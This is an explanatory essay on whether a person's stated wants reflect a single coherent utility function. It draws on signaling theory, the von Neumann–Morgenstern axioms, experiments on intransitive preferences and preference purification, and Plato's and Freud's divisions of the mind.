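# Conflicting sub-agents in one mind, and whether "what I want" names a coherent utility function

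## What the argument claims

Some writers argue that a mind contains several processes with different aims, and that when a person says "I want X", the words come from a mixture of these processes, some of which have more to do with looking good or escaping blame than with X. These writers reject the idea that "I want X" is a rough report of how high X stands in the speaker's utility function. Economists and decision theorists use a utility function to describe a person by assigning numbers to outcomes, such that the person prefers whichever outcome has the higher number.

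A woman tells a friend, "I want to volunteer on Saturdays," thinking of a local food bank. She could also rest at home or work paid overtime. Her sentence is a stated want, which is what a person says, aloud or to herself, that she wants. If she then stays home most weeks, an economist who watched her would infer a revealed preference for rest, which is a preference inferred from her choices rather than her words. She need not be lying in any ordinary sense, but it is not obvious what her friend has learned from what she said.

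### The comment of 2011

A reader stated the argument briefly in a 2011 comment on an online essay about how far people have goals at all. The essay used two terms from psychiatry. A desire is ego-syntonic if the person feels it as her own and endorses it, and ego-dystonic if she feels it as alien and unwelcome. The woman's wish to volunteer is ego-syntonic. Her desire to stay on the sofa on a Saturday morning, when she is due at the food bank in an hour, is ego-dystonic, though the same desire might not trouble her on a free weekend. The essay gave ego-syntonic goals more weight. It treated a dieter's craving for a cookie as a mere urge, because the dieter would gladly press a button to remove it, and a long-held ambition as more like a genuine preference.

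The commenter challenged the respectable half of this division, writing that for many people the ego, the superego, the prefrontal cortex and "the many shards of Azathoth" are all different things and hard to tell apart. In Freud's theory, the ego is the part of the mind that deals with reality, and the superego is the part that judges by moral standards. The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the brain, involved in planning, control and weighing options. Azathoth, a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, is used here as a joking name for evolution, and the shards are the many separate drives that natural selection has left in people. The list mixes Freud's concepts with a brain region, so it isn't an inventory of the mind's parts, but the commenter's point requires only that a person has several sources of wanting and cannot easily tell which one is at work.

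The commenter then draws on self-observation, taking the most favourable case, an "I want to do X" that is ego-syntonic and survives reflection. They interpret its "I" as "the spaciotemporal coalition of mind fragments who are currently reflecting". Even then, they found that the sentence partly meant other things, including "I want to signal virtue Y" and "I am afraid of being seen as a person who doesn't do X".

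Put volunteering for X and generosity for Y. The woman's sentence may partly mean that she wants people to notice her generosity, or that she dreads being the one friend who does nothing, or that she dreads people thinking she does not even rate generosity highly. Some of the readings on the commenter's list need no audience. She may find the thought of not volunteering unpleasant in itself. She may want to believe that she wants to volunteer, or fear what would follow if she stopped believing it. (In an addition to the comment, its writer conceded that "afraid" was too narrow a word and that "find aversive" would be more accurate.)

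The commenter thought that each reading refers to a different mechanism, possibly in a different part of the brain. Whether or not that is so, the readings imply different behavior. Suppose the food bank closes. If the woman wants hungry people to eat, she will look for another one. If she wants people to notice her generosity, she will also look for another, perhaps where her friends are more likely to see her. If she dreads blame, she may feel relieved, since nobody can blame her for a closure. If she wants to believe that she is the sort of person who volunteers, she can keep saying the sentence for years without contacting another food bank.

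### Urges, goals, preferences and values

Part of the trouble is that "want" covers several different things. An urge is a pull towards doing something here and now, and it often fades when its trigger goes away. Garcia and adamShimi's *Goal-Directedness* defines a goal as a state of the world that an agent tries to achieve. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. A value is a standard for judging which goals and preferences are worth having.

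The woman's one sentence can reflect all of these. She may feel an urge to sign up just after watching a film about poverty. She may have the goal of keeping the food bank staffed. She may prefer volunteering to resting, which leaves open how she ranks volunteering against overtime. And she may value generosity, which helps her decide what sort of goals to have but does not specify Saturdays or food banks.

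Saying that someone has a goal implies the most about the rest of their behaviour. On Garcia and adamShimi's account, a goal-directed agent may represent the end state it wants, compare it with the current state of the world, and plan how to get there. If volunteering is the woman's goal in this sense, she should be finding out about shifts and turning down overtime that clashes with them. The essay *Urges vs. Goals* describes a student, Joe, who fails a test of this kind. Joe studies for long hours and is proud of how driven he is to make something of himself. But at his desk he doodles and looks out of the window, and when someone sends him a link about which degrees lead to the highest lifetime earnings, he doesn't get round to reading it. The essay considers whether this means Joe doesn't really care about making something of himself. Its title compares urges and goals to anticipation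 and belief. A man can believe that a house has no ghosts and still brace himself for one on the landing. Joe may likewise have a goal that his urges don't lead him to pursue.

### The four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. Several processes with different aims shape what a person does.
2. The sentence "I want X" comes from a mixture of these processes.
3. Some of the processes aim at social effects, and introspection cannot measure how much each one contributes.
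4. A utility function needs one consistent ranking of the options.

The 2011 comment contains the first two premises and a more cautious version of the third. It does not mention utility functions. The fourth premise comes from decision theory, although the essay the comment was posted under had already contrasted creatures that maximise utility with creatures that merely carry out behaviours.

In *First Person Plural*, an article for *The Atlantic*, the psychologist Bloom (2008) finds versions of Premise 1 in Plato and in David Hume, who compared the soul to a commonwealth. Bloom defends a strong form of the premise, in which different selves continually appear and disappear within each brain, want different things, and fight for control. He borrows an illustration from the economist Thomas Schelling, who as a boy saw a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition and resolved to toughen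 himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. The warm boy who made that decision each evening was replaced in the night by a cold boy, who was too cold to fetch the blanket and swore to put it back the next day. At the next bedtime the warm boy was in charge again, and he always made the same choice.

Bloom contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who said that if a community of computers lives in his head, somebody had better be in charge of it, and that it had better be him. Premise 1 is compatible with both views, because Fodor's executive could still hear from advisers with different aims. In the woman's case, the premise requires only that sympathy, tiredness and worry about money each influence what she does, and that they do not all push the same way. These influences need not be sub-agents, which are parts of one mind that each have a goal of their own and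 act on their own information to reach it.

Premise 2 moves from what people do to what they say. The essay *Secrets of the eliminati* gives a useful example about belief rather than wanting. A man thinks "I don't believe in ghosts" but won't linger by a creaky staircase at midnight. The essay's explanation is behaviourist, meaning that it appeals only to the rewards and punishments that follow each piece of behaviour. The man keeps thinking the sentence because it makes him feel intelligent and modern, and he leaves the staircase because it frightens him. The two behaviours have different rewards, so they need not agree. Saying "I want to volunteer on Saturdays" is also a behaviour. Its reward is the friend's approval at dinner, while the reward for a lie-in comes on Saturday morning. The premise adds that the sentence has more than one source, so the person may say it out of real sympathy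 for the people at the food bank as well as a wish for approval.

Premise 3 depends on the notion of a signal, which is behaviour that serves to make others believe something about oneself, whether or not one intends it. *Some noise on signaling* (Askell 2017) distinguishes two measures of a signal. Its sender value is how much the resulting change in the receiver's credence, or degree of belief, is worth to the sender. Its accuracy is how much closer it moves the receiver to an accurate credence. Suppose the friend thought it 50 per cent likely that the woman was generous, and after hearing her sentence thinks it 70 per cent likely. The sender value is what those 20 points are worth to the woman, whether or not she is generous. The accuracy depends on whether she is, because the sentence has moved the friend towards the truth if she is generous and away from it if she isn't. A process that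 aims only at sender value will therefore produce the sentence in both cases.

Such a process does not have to be a conscious plan. In Askell's example, a tenured professor at a seminar asks a naive question that any graduate student would be afraid to ask, and as a side effect shows everyone that they have tenure. The online essay *The curse of identity* describes people whose aims are social, though they might deny it. Some want to be writers but do not want to write. Others try a self-help technique once or twice and then drop it, because they wanted to be seen working towards a goal, and a couple of attempts are enough for that.

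Actions can be signals too. The Breakthrough Institute's *Virtue Signaling for the Environment isn't Working* reports the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's distinction between cheap talk, such as bumper stickers and social media posts, and signals that demand a lot over a long time, such as months of volunteering for a political campaign. The woman's sentence is cheap talk by this standard. A year of Saturdays at the food bank would be better evidence of generosity, but it would not show that she had no social aims.

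A social aim also doesn't require anyone to be watching. Skeptic's *The Good Side of Virtue Signaling* describes Jordan and Rand's account, in which human minds are adapted to settings where reputation is usually at stake, so the same habits persist when nobody can see. On that account, the wish for approval could shape what the woman says to herself, alone in her kitchen. The article also objects to calling moral feeling fake because it has a reputational use, since people want both to be good and to be seen as good. Premise 3 is compatible with that objection because it requires only that the social aims have some share in the sentence, even a small one.

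The second half of the premise concerns the size of the share. The 2011 commenter found the mixture hard to break down and was unsure whether the Pareto principle applied, meaning that a few causes accounted for most of it, or whether introspection could identify the biggest causes even if it did. The premise as listed above makes the stronger claim that introspection cannot identify them. This matters because a known distortion does little harm. Anyone whose bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy can subtract two kilos. If the woman knew how much of her sentence came from the wish for approval, she and her friend could discount it by that much.

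Premise 4 is about representing preferences with numbers. If a woman picks volunteering over rest or overtime, and rest over overtime, we can describe her preferences by giving volunteering a 3, rest a 2 and overtime a 1. She may care about hungry people, her back and her rent at once, as long as her preferences put the options in one order. Preferences are called coherent if they meet the conditions for such numbers to exist.

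### Two conclusions

Premises 2 and 3 lead to the conclusion that stated wants are poor evidence of a person's goals, even for the person stating them. Premises 1 and 4 point towards a different conclusion, that no single utility function exists for "what I want" to name. To reach it, the argument must also claim that the processes in a person's head do not settle into a single ranking. Having several aims does not rule out such a ranking, since a shopper who cares about both price and taste can still rank every loaf in the bakery.

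Either conclusion can be true without the other, though it is easy to infer one from the other because both make "I want X" seem less definite than it sounds.

Suppose first that the woman always ranks rest above overtime and overtime above volunteering, and acts on that ranking every week. Because her friend admires people who volunteer, she tells the friend that she wants to volunteer. Her words are then a poor guide to her goals, but she still has a utility function, with 3 for rest, 2 for overtime and 1 for volunteering. What she tells her friend can fit into it too, if she ranks a day at home with a reputation for generosity above a day at home without one.

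Suppose instead that she is completely candid and knows herself well. Between volunteering and resting, she volunteers, because idleness makes her feel guilty. Between resting and overtime, she rests, because the week has been long. Between overtime and volunteering, she takes the overtime, because if she is going to be on her feet all day, she would rather earn something. She announces each want beforehand and acts on it, so her stated wants are excellent evidence of what she is after, and her friend can use them to predict every one of these choices. But no utility function fits the choices. It would have to give volunteering a higher number than rest, rest a higher number than overtime, and overtime a higher number than volunteering, so the number for volunteering would be higher than itself.

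## What makes a set of wants a utility function

The candid woman's choices run in a circle. If she can compare each pair of three options, only a circle can rule out a utility function over them. Decision theorists state the requirements for a utility function as two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any two options, she prefers one or ranks them equally. Transitivity means that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.

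### From choices to a ranking

The three Saturday options form three pairs. If we ignore ties, she can settle each pair in two ways, so there are eight possible patterns of preference. Six of them rank the options from best to worst, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction.

We can turn an orderly pattern into numbers by giving each option one point, plus another for every option she prefers it to. Volunteering, rest and overtime, in that order, again get 3, 2 and 1. The method works because of transitivity. If she prefers A to B, she also prefers A to everything ranked below B, so A gets more points. If her preferences form a circle, she prefers each option to exactly one other, so all three get 2 points, as if she didn't mind which she did. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, notes that transitivity is necessary and sufficient for a numerical scale of this kind,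 provided the options are finite in number or can be listed one after another.

People may often fail to meet the completeness requirement. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* describes someone who wants a glass of cold water and also wants to catch a flight later that day. He may have no preference between the two until he learns that fetching the water will make him miss the plane. Until then he has two wants and no ranking of them. Experiments seldom detect such gaps because they usually require people to choose, and people will pick an option even when they have no preference.

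### Gambles

A ranking gives only an order, so the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe the woman's preferences no better than 100, 7 and 0. To measure how much a person prefers one option to another, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered choices between gambles and added two conditions.

The first is continuity. Suppose she prefers volunteering to rest and rest to overtime, and a manager offers to draw lots for the overtime shift. If she wins, she volunteers, and if she loses, she works overtime. Continuity means that at some chance of winning, she would be indifferent between the draw and resting. Someone who would refuse any chance of overtime, however small, violates continuity.

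The second condition is independence. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) uses a version in which a person who chooses gamble p over gamble q will also choose a mixture of p with a third gamble r over the same mixture of q with r. If the woman prefers rest to overtime, she should also prefer a coin toss between the food bank and rest to a coin toss between the food bank and overtime.

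Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when the outcomes can be given numbers such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability, or U(p) = Σ p(x)u(x), where p(x) is the probability of outcome x and u(x) is its number. Her preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, which is arbitrary, as it is for a temperature scale.

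Let volunteering have a utility of 1 and overtime a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between resting for certain and a 70 per cent chance of volunteering (with overtime otherwise), then rest has a utility of 0.7. An even chance of rest or overtime is worth 0.35 to her, so she should prefer a 40 per cent chance of volunteering (with overtime otherwise), which is worth 0.4. We can thus use one measurement to predict her choice between gambles that nobody has offered her yet.

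Independence is the condition that people most famously break. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give a version of the Allais paradox that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954. There are two situations, with a choice of two gambles in each:

| | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1, Gamble 1 | – | 100% | – |
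| Situation 1, Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Situation 2, Gamble 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| Situation 2, Gamble 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people take Gamble 1 in the first situation and Gamble 4 in the second, but no assignment of utilities fits both choices. Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, $500,000 has utility a, and $2,500,000 has utility b. Preferring Gamble 1 means that a is greater than 0.10b + 0.89a, so 0.11a is greater than 0.10b. Preferring Gamble 4 means that 0.10b is greater than 0.11a, which contradicts this. The two situations differ only in the 89 per cent of cases where the person's choice makes no difference, which pay $500,000 in the first situation and nothing in the second. Under independence, that shared part should not matter. Savage wrote that in reversing his own preference he had corrected an error. But expected utility theory does not settle which preference someone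 should reverse, since choosing Gambles 1 and 3 is as consistent with the theory as choosing 2 and 4.

### What the numbers stand for

Economists now treat utility as a way of describing preferences, but some once treated it as a quantity of pleasure. In *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, Moscati (2004) recounts that Francis Edgeworth, writing in 1881, took the unit of utility to be the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive. In 1892, Irving Fisher proposed looking at decisions instead. In his view, if someone chooses one thing over another, the chosen thing has more utility for him. Fisher left it to psychologists to determine whether the person chose it out of pleasure, duty or fear.

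On Fisher's approach, a woman who volunteers out of sympathy and a woman who volunteers because she dreads blame can have the same utility function over the three Saturdays. Volunteering has a utility of 3 because each woman prefers it, so the number can't explain why she volunteers. The theorem holds whether or not her brain contains a quantity that rises and falls with these numbers.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) points out that this approach treats preferences as black boxes, which lets economists build models without knowing anyone's reasons. He thinks this leaves out too much if one wants to know what people value. One of his examples is a test called "Less Is More". A child points to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and receives the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule. An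 observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

Adults' choices can also mislead us about what they want. Fanciullo discusses Jill, who would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. It is natural to say that she prefers wine, and also natural to say that, given the promise, she prefers water. Fanciullo distinguishes a genuine preference, which reflects only what attracts or repels her, from a behavioural preference, which reflects everything that moves her to act. A utility function inferred from Jill's choices ranks water above wine, but if she says she wants wine, she is truthfully reporting her genuine preference. So a gap between a stated want and a choice does not show that the speaker was insincere.

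### Money pumps

The best-known argument for transitivity is that a person with circular preferences will pay to end up where she started. Suppose the woman has agreed to work overtime. She prefers rest, so she pays a colleague £1 to take the shift. She prefers volunteering to rest, so she pays £1 to book a late place on the food bank's rota. She prefers overtime to volunteering, so she pays £1 to get her shift back. She is now working overtime again with £3 less, and given her preferences she would make the same trades again.

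But if she knows that three trades lead back to overtime, she can refuse the first, even though she would prefer a day of rest if she could keep it. A defender of the argument then needs a series of offers that would work against someone who plans ahead, and that requires further assumptions about how she expects to choose later.

A deeper objection is that, by her own preferences, she has not lost £3 for nothing, because she bought three improvements at £1 each. An onlooker who calls this a loss is comparing her first position directly with her last. She agrees that overtime with the £3 is better than overtime without it, but she also agrees with each of the steps, and the argument must give her a reason to trust the single comparison over the other three. If she were already coherent, the loss would be an obvious reason to avoid the trades. Since she isn't, her preferences give her reasons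 both to make the trades and to avoid them.

Even if the money pump argument succeeds, it concerns how she ought to arrange her preferences. She may have circular preferences all her life and never meet anyone who offers the right trades in the right order. But the argument does suggest that people who notice a circle in their preferences will want to get out of it, and experimenters can check whether they do.

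### How finely to describe the outcomes

The woman's choices can fit a utility function if resting after refusing overtime and resting after refusing the food bank count as different outcomes. She volunteers rather than rests because idleness makes her feel guilty, and presumably she would feel guiltier about resting if she had turned down the food bank than if she had turned down overtime. If rest after refusing overtime is assigned a 4, overtime a 3, volunteering a 2, and rest after refusing the food bank a 1, she always chooses the option with the higher number. The earlier proof that no utility function fits her choices assumed that a day of rest is the same outcome whatever she gave up for it.

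This seems fair, because the guilt is a real part of her day, but the method has no natural limit. If we label each outcome with the date and the rejected alternative, then assign 1 to everything she does and 0 to everything she doesn't, she maximises a utility function whatever she does. The same is true of a man who decides everything by tossing a coin. We also can't use such a function to predict what she will do next Saturday, because those outcomes have a new date and no numbers yet.

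Špecián (2019), in *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences*, uses an example that shows how inferring preferences only from choices can easily hide a conflict. The economist Richard Thaler tells of dinner guests who were spoiling their appetites on a bowl of cashews and were glad when he took it away. Suppose they had said that they wanted to stop eating, but carried on. Someone who looks only at choices would conclude that they preferred eating cashews while complaining about it to, say, eating cashews while chatting about the weather, and would not accept any remark they made as evidence of conflict.

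The claim that a person has a utility function therefore needs limits on how outcomes are described. A sensible limit is to separate two outcomes only if there is some reason, other than rescuing the theory, to think the person cares about the difference. This allows outcomes to be separated by guilt but not by date alone. It also helps to fix the descriptions before looking at the choices, so that the choices can count against them. If guilt explains why the woman won't rest when she could be at the food bank, she should be more willing to rest on a weekend when the food bank has all the helpers it needs.

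The sentence "I want to volunteer on Saturdays" doesn't specify what the alternative to volunteering is. For sentences like this to report someone's utility function, the function has to cover outcomes about as coarse as the ones people talk about. The woman has a utility function over finer outcomes, such as volunteering when the alternative is rest, but none over the coarse ones, so volunteering still has no single position in a ranking for her to report.

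### Circles in the laboratory

The mathematician Kenneth May ran an early test of transitivity, which Moscati describes. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time and on separate occasions, without allowing ties. The partners differed as follows:

| | Intelligence | Beauty | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner x | highest | lowest | middle |
| Partner y | middle | highest | lowest |
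| Partner z | lowest | middle | highest |

Seventeen students, or 27 per cent, had circular preferences. That share alone is weak evidence, since students who tossed coins would have produced circles a quarter of the time (two of the eight possible patterns). But coin tosses would have produced circles in both directions, whereas all seventeen students preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. This is the circle that results from always choosing the person who is better on two of the three qualities, as in a majority vote among the qualities. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) concluded that in many economic situations utility theory fails to describe people's preferences even approximately. That conclusion goes far beyond the evidence from 17 students choosing among three imaginary spouses, especially since May had designed the options to produce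 a circle.

Other experimenters of the period put circles down to noise. The sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students judge which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13, and then do it all again two months later. Moscati reports 341 circular patterns in the first round and 336 in the second, with only three students avoiding them altogether. More than 90 per cent of the first round's circles did not recur, however, and the rest involved crimes that the students had ranked very close together. Rose blamed carelessness and forced choices between things that people saw as equal. (He was asking about judgments of seriousness rather than preferences, so his result carries over to wants only by analogy.)

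Tversky's 1969 experiments are harder to explain in this way because he had people repeat each choice many times. He used five gambles, the first of which paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before but was 1/24 more likely to win, so the last paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. He showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences hard to see. Tversky expected people to compare neighbouring gambles by their prizes and distant ones by their chances of winning.

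He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and tested them once a week for five weeks, showing each of them every pair 20 times. Because students sometimes changed their choices, he counted a student as preferring a gamble if she chose it more than half the time. Six of the eight had circular preferences by this definition, and for five of them the departure from transitivity was statistically significant. One student chose the first gamble over the second 75 per cent of the time, the second over the third 85 per cent, the third over the fourth 80 per cent, and the fourth over the fifth 85 per cent. Yet she chose the first over the fifth only 15 per cent of the time.

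In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students for the main session and tailored the applicants to the thresholds those students had shown earlier. Choices were circular in 31 per cent of the sets of three applicants, compared with the 20 per cent expected from people with transitive preferences who sometimes waver.

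None of the 15 participants realised that their preferences were circular, and a few denied it emphatically and asked to see the record. One student, after seeing his record, decided he must have made a mistake. When Tversky explained the rule he seemed to be following, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

Tversky selected these students and designed the options specially, and he said explicitly that he was not asking whether people's preferences are transitive in general. He also tested 36 new students on the original gambles and on other sets. Thirteen met his screening test for circularity with the original set, but only 6 did when the odds were further apart, and 8 when the prizes were closer together.

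Circular preferences are not evidence that several parts of a mind want different things, because a single process with one aim, such as getting the best gamble, can produce them. Tversky's students seem to have compared gambles one feature at a time and ignored differences too small to notice. He proved that when people choose by adding up such differences across three or more features, their preferences are transitive only if each difference counts in exact proportion to its size. Anyone who chooses this way but ignores small differences will therefore have circular preferences among some set of options.

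### When people see their own violations

Nielsen and Rehbeck set out to answer the question raised by the student who could not decide whether he had made a mistake. They first asked 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, which of six rules, including transitivity and independence, they wanted their choices to follow. Another of the six, independence of irrelevant alternatives, means that someone who picks an option from a set of three will also pick it from any two that include it. If the woman picks volunteering from all three Saturdays, she should still pick it over rest when there is no overtime.

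If a participant accepted transitivity as a rule, and then chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters might pay her as if she had chosen A over C, without asking her. On average, about 85 per cent of participants accepted each rule on these terms. To check that participants weren't just agreeing with everything, the experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one requiring anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer C to A. Only about 10 per cent accepted these.

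The participants then chose between lotteries that had led people to break these rules in earlier studies. Those who had signed up to follow a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not signed up, a difference that was not statistically significant. People's stated want to follow a rule, even when backed by money, did not predict whether they followed it.

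Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each of their rules that they had broken, alongside the choices that broke it. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. In 47 per cent of cases they changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13 per cent they dropped the rule and kept their choices, and in 37 per cent they left the inconsistency in place.

The average hides large differences between the rules. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data, giving equal weight to each person who had broken a given rule. For transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, people were more likely to correct their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its deliberately unappealing opposite. For the other four rules, including independence, there was no reliable difference. A new online experiment on irrelevant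 alternatives, with 451 people, found the same pattern with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

The result for independence fits with experiments cited by Bayle and colleagues. In studies by Slovic and Tversky in 1974, and by Humphrey and Kruse fifty years later, people kept breaking independence after hearing Savage's case for it. These studies gave people arguments about particular choices, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck first taught the rules in the abstract. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both approaches as involving some sort of education or preaching, so neither shows how people would judge their choices on their own.

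There is fair evidence that many people regard circular preferences as a mistake and would rather have an orderly ranking, but much less that they want their choices between gambles to meet the stronger von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The claim that "what I want" names a utility function is therefore better supported if it means a ranking of options than if it means a set of numbers that also governs choices between gambles.

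### Is there a coherent agent underneath?

If people would correct their violations after thinking harder, perhaps they have coherent preferences all along and make errors in acting on them. Many behavioural economists work with some version of this idea. They work out what someone would have chosen without the mistakes and treat that as what she really prefers, a method the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for instance, describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

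Infante and colleagues argue that this approach depends on an unstated picture of a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell accounts for the errors, and psychologists can study it. Nobody explains how the inner agent works or where its preferences come from, and its rationality is an assumption.

Their best examples are cases where correcting the mistake doesn't settle what the person wants. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had just received the same mug, and could sell it back, wanted a median of $7.12. Perfect reasoning might lead someone to use the same price in both cases, but it would not determine which price. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they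 chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The hour of choosing seems a poor reason for wanting a Mars bar next week, but logic alone doesn't settle whether to choose the Mars bar or an apple.

Infante and colleagues accept that it is sometimes reasonable to talk about true preferences. A household that picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity has made a mistake, because we can rank the tariffs by price without knowing anyone's tastes. Mugs and snacks have no such independent ranking, and it is hard to see what would provide one for Saturdays.

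After Hausman replied, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in *'On the Econ within'* that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) later defended purification without assuming an inner agent. Beck argues that purification requires only structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and not procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. On this view, we can ask what a person's preferences would look like if they were consistent without supposing that a consistent set already exists in her mind.

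This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't settle the mug's price, because either $3.12 or $7.12 is consistent if the person sticks to it. And if coherent preferences are a standard we hold the person to, and nothing inside her yet matches it, then she cannot be reporting those preferences when she says "what I want".

Špecián reviews two other proposals, both by economists, for identifying people's true preferences. One treats choices as suspect if they are passive, complicated, spread over time, made with little experience or influenced by marketing. The other favours choices that are well informed, considered and active, and prefers long-run choices to impulsive ones. Špecián objects that few choices would pass a strict version of the first test, and that the terms are vague. He also thinks that people who report sensible long-run preferences may be saying what sounds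 good. If he is right, the considered answer is sometimes the one most influenced by other people's approval, and a test that favours it will select for the problematic influence described in Premise 3.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's data cannot show whether people find their coherent preferences or make them up, because participants revised their choices in a single session of about an hour. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can remove the cycle by reversing any one of these choices, and each reversal leaves a different ranking. Retesting participants a month later, once they had forgotten their first revisions, could help to settle the question, since anyone who had a ranking all along should reverse the same choice again.

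## What counts as a sub-agent

Circular choices like those of Tversky's students do little to support Premise 1, the claim that several processes with different aims shape what a person does. A much older argument that the mind has parts starts with someone who wants a drink and refuses it at the same time.

### The thirsty man who will not drink

The argument comes from Book IV of Plato's *Republic*. Socrates asks whether we learn with one part of ourselves, feel anger with another and desire food and drink with a third, or whether we do each with the whole soul. To decide, he relies on the principle that the same thing never does or undergoes opposites in the same respect, in relation to the same thing and at the same time. If we find such opposites in the soul, more than one thing must be at work there.

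In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that the same part of a thing can't do opposite things at the same time. A man who stands still while waving his hands is no exception, because one part of him is at rest and another is moving. Socrates then points out that thirsty people sometimes refuse to drink, so something in the soul urges them to drink and something else stops them. The refusal comes from calculation, perhaps that the drink would be bad for them, while the urge comes from the state of the body. He calls these two sources the reasoning part and the appetitive part, and he adds a spirited part, which gets angry.

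The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that Plato's argument for dividing the soul confuses two kinds of incompatibility, an objection that Barry and Nally discuss in *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*. A man cannot both drink and not drink, but he can want to drink and also want not to. It would be a contradiction only if he wanted a drink and at the same time had no desire for one. The objection threatens Plato's premise that desire and rejection are opposite ways of acting or being affected, which *Relatives in Plato's Partition Argument* (2015) lists as one of the argument's numbered steps.

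One might defend this premise by treating desires as pushes and pulls, as Plato's wording suggests. Barry and Nally doubt that this helps. They imagine a body without parts under two equal forces, one pushing it away and one pulling it back. The body stays where it is, and no contradiction arises.

Their own defence appeals to what desires dispose people to do. They argue that a soul does what it wants, other things being equal, and that in a soul without parts other things are always equal. If such a soul wanted both to drink and not to drink, it would therefore do both, which is impossible, so a soul in conflict must have parts. This is only the outline, and they think that a simple version of it fails. The doubtful step is the claim that other things are always equal. If a second desire is enough to make them unequal, an undivided soul could have both desires and act on the stronger.

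Even if the defence works, it shows that the soul is complex, and a complex thing need not contain agents. Price (2008), in *Are Plato's Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?*, compares two readings. On the strong reading, which Christopher Bobonich and Hendrik Lorenz defend, appetite itself is thirsty and reason itself forbids. On the weak reading, the whole man is thirsty in one respect and unwilling to drink in another. Plato's comparison of the thirsty man to an archer fits both readings, because we can say either that one of the archer's hands pushes the bow away while the other draws it near, or that he pushes with one hand and pulls with the other.

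Price leans towards the weak reading, mainly because the parts have so little privacy. They share the same perceptions, and reason can inspect whatever appetite desires. If each part were a separate subject, a person would be like conjoined triplets, and it would be a mystery how one triplet knew about another's desires without having them. Price allows that some bodily mechanism might copy the contents of each part to the others. But he asks what we would gain by giving the desires separate owners if they then interact just as they would in one mind.

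The thirsty man does support Premise 1, which requires only that some influences push in different directions. Whether any of these influences is a sub-agent depends on what else we can attribute to it, and theorists have disagreed widely about that.

### Ways of dividing a mind

In *The Ego and the Id* (1923), Sigmund Freud divided the mind into the id, the ego and the superego. The id holds the drives and wants them satisfied whatever the circumstances. The ego looks for something the person can do, and the superego makes her feel guilty when she falls short of its standards. On a Saturday morning, the woman's id would keep her on the sofa, her superego would reproach her for it, and her ego would have to get her to the food bank or find an acceptable excuse for staying home.

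Each of Freud's three agencies has an aim, but only the ego has much grasp of the world. Psychologists today accept that much of mental life happens outside awareness, but few researchers treat the three agencies as working parts of the mind. One difficulty is that the theory rules out little. Whether a woman volunteers or stays at home, it can explain her choice by saying that her superego or her id prevailed.

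Davidson (1982), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, set aside the empirical questions and defended only some very general claims of Freud's, such as that the mind contains semi-independent structures. He thought we need such structures to explain how people can act against their own judgement. In an example he adapted from Freud, a man picks up a branch from a park path, in case someone trips over it, and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home, he realises that the branch may be sticking out and still be dangerous. He judges that, all things considered, going back is not worth the time and trouble, but he gets off and goes back anyway.

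The man's concern for passers-by gives him a reason to return. Davidson is puzzled that the man ignores his own principle that he should do whatever he judges best. In Davidson's explanation, the wish to move the branch plays two roles. The man first weighs it against other considerations and decides that they outweigh it. The wish then causes him to disregard the principle without being a reason to disregard it, so a mental state can cause something without being a reason for it.

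Between two people, a mental state in one often causes an action by the other without being a reason for it. A gardener grows a beautiful flower hoping that a neighbour will come in, and the neighbour comes in to look at it. The gardener's hope caused the visit, but it was not the neighbour's reason for visiting. Davidson argues that we have to understand the man on the tram in a similar way, by supposing that his mind has parts, each more consistent than the whole, and that what happens in one part can affect another without being a reason for the effect.

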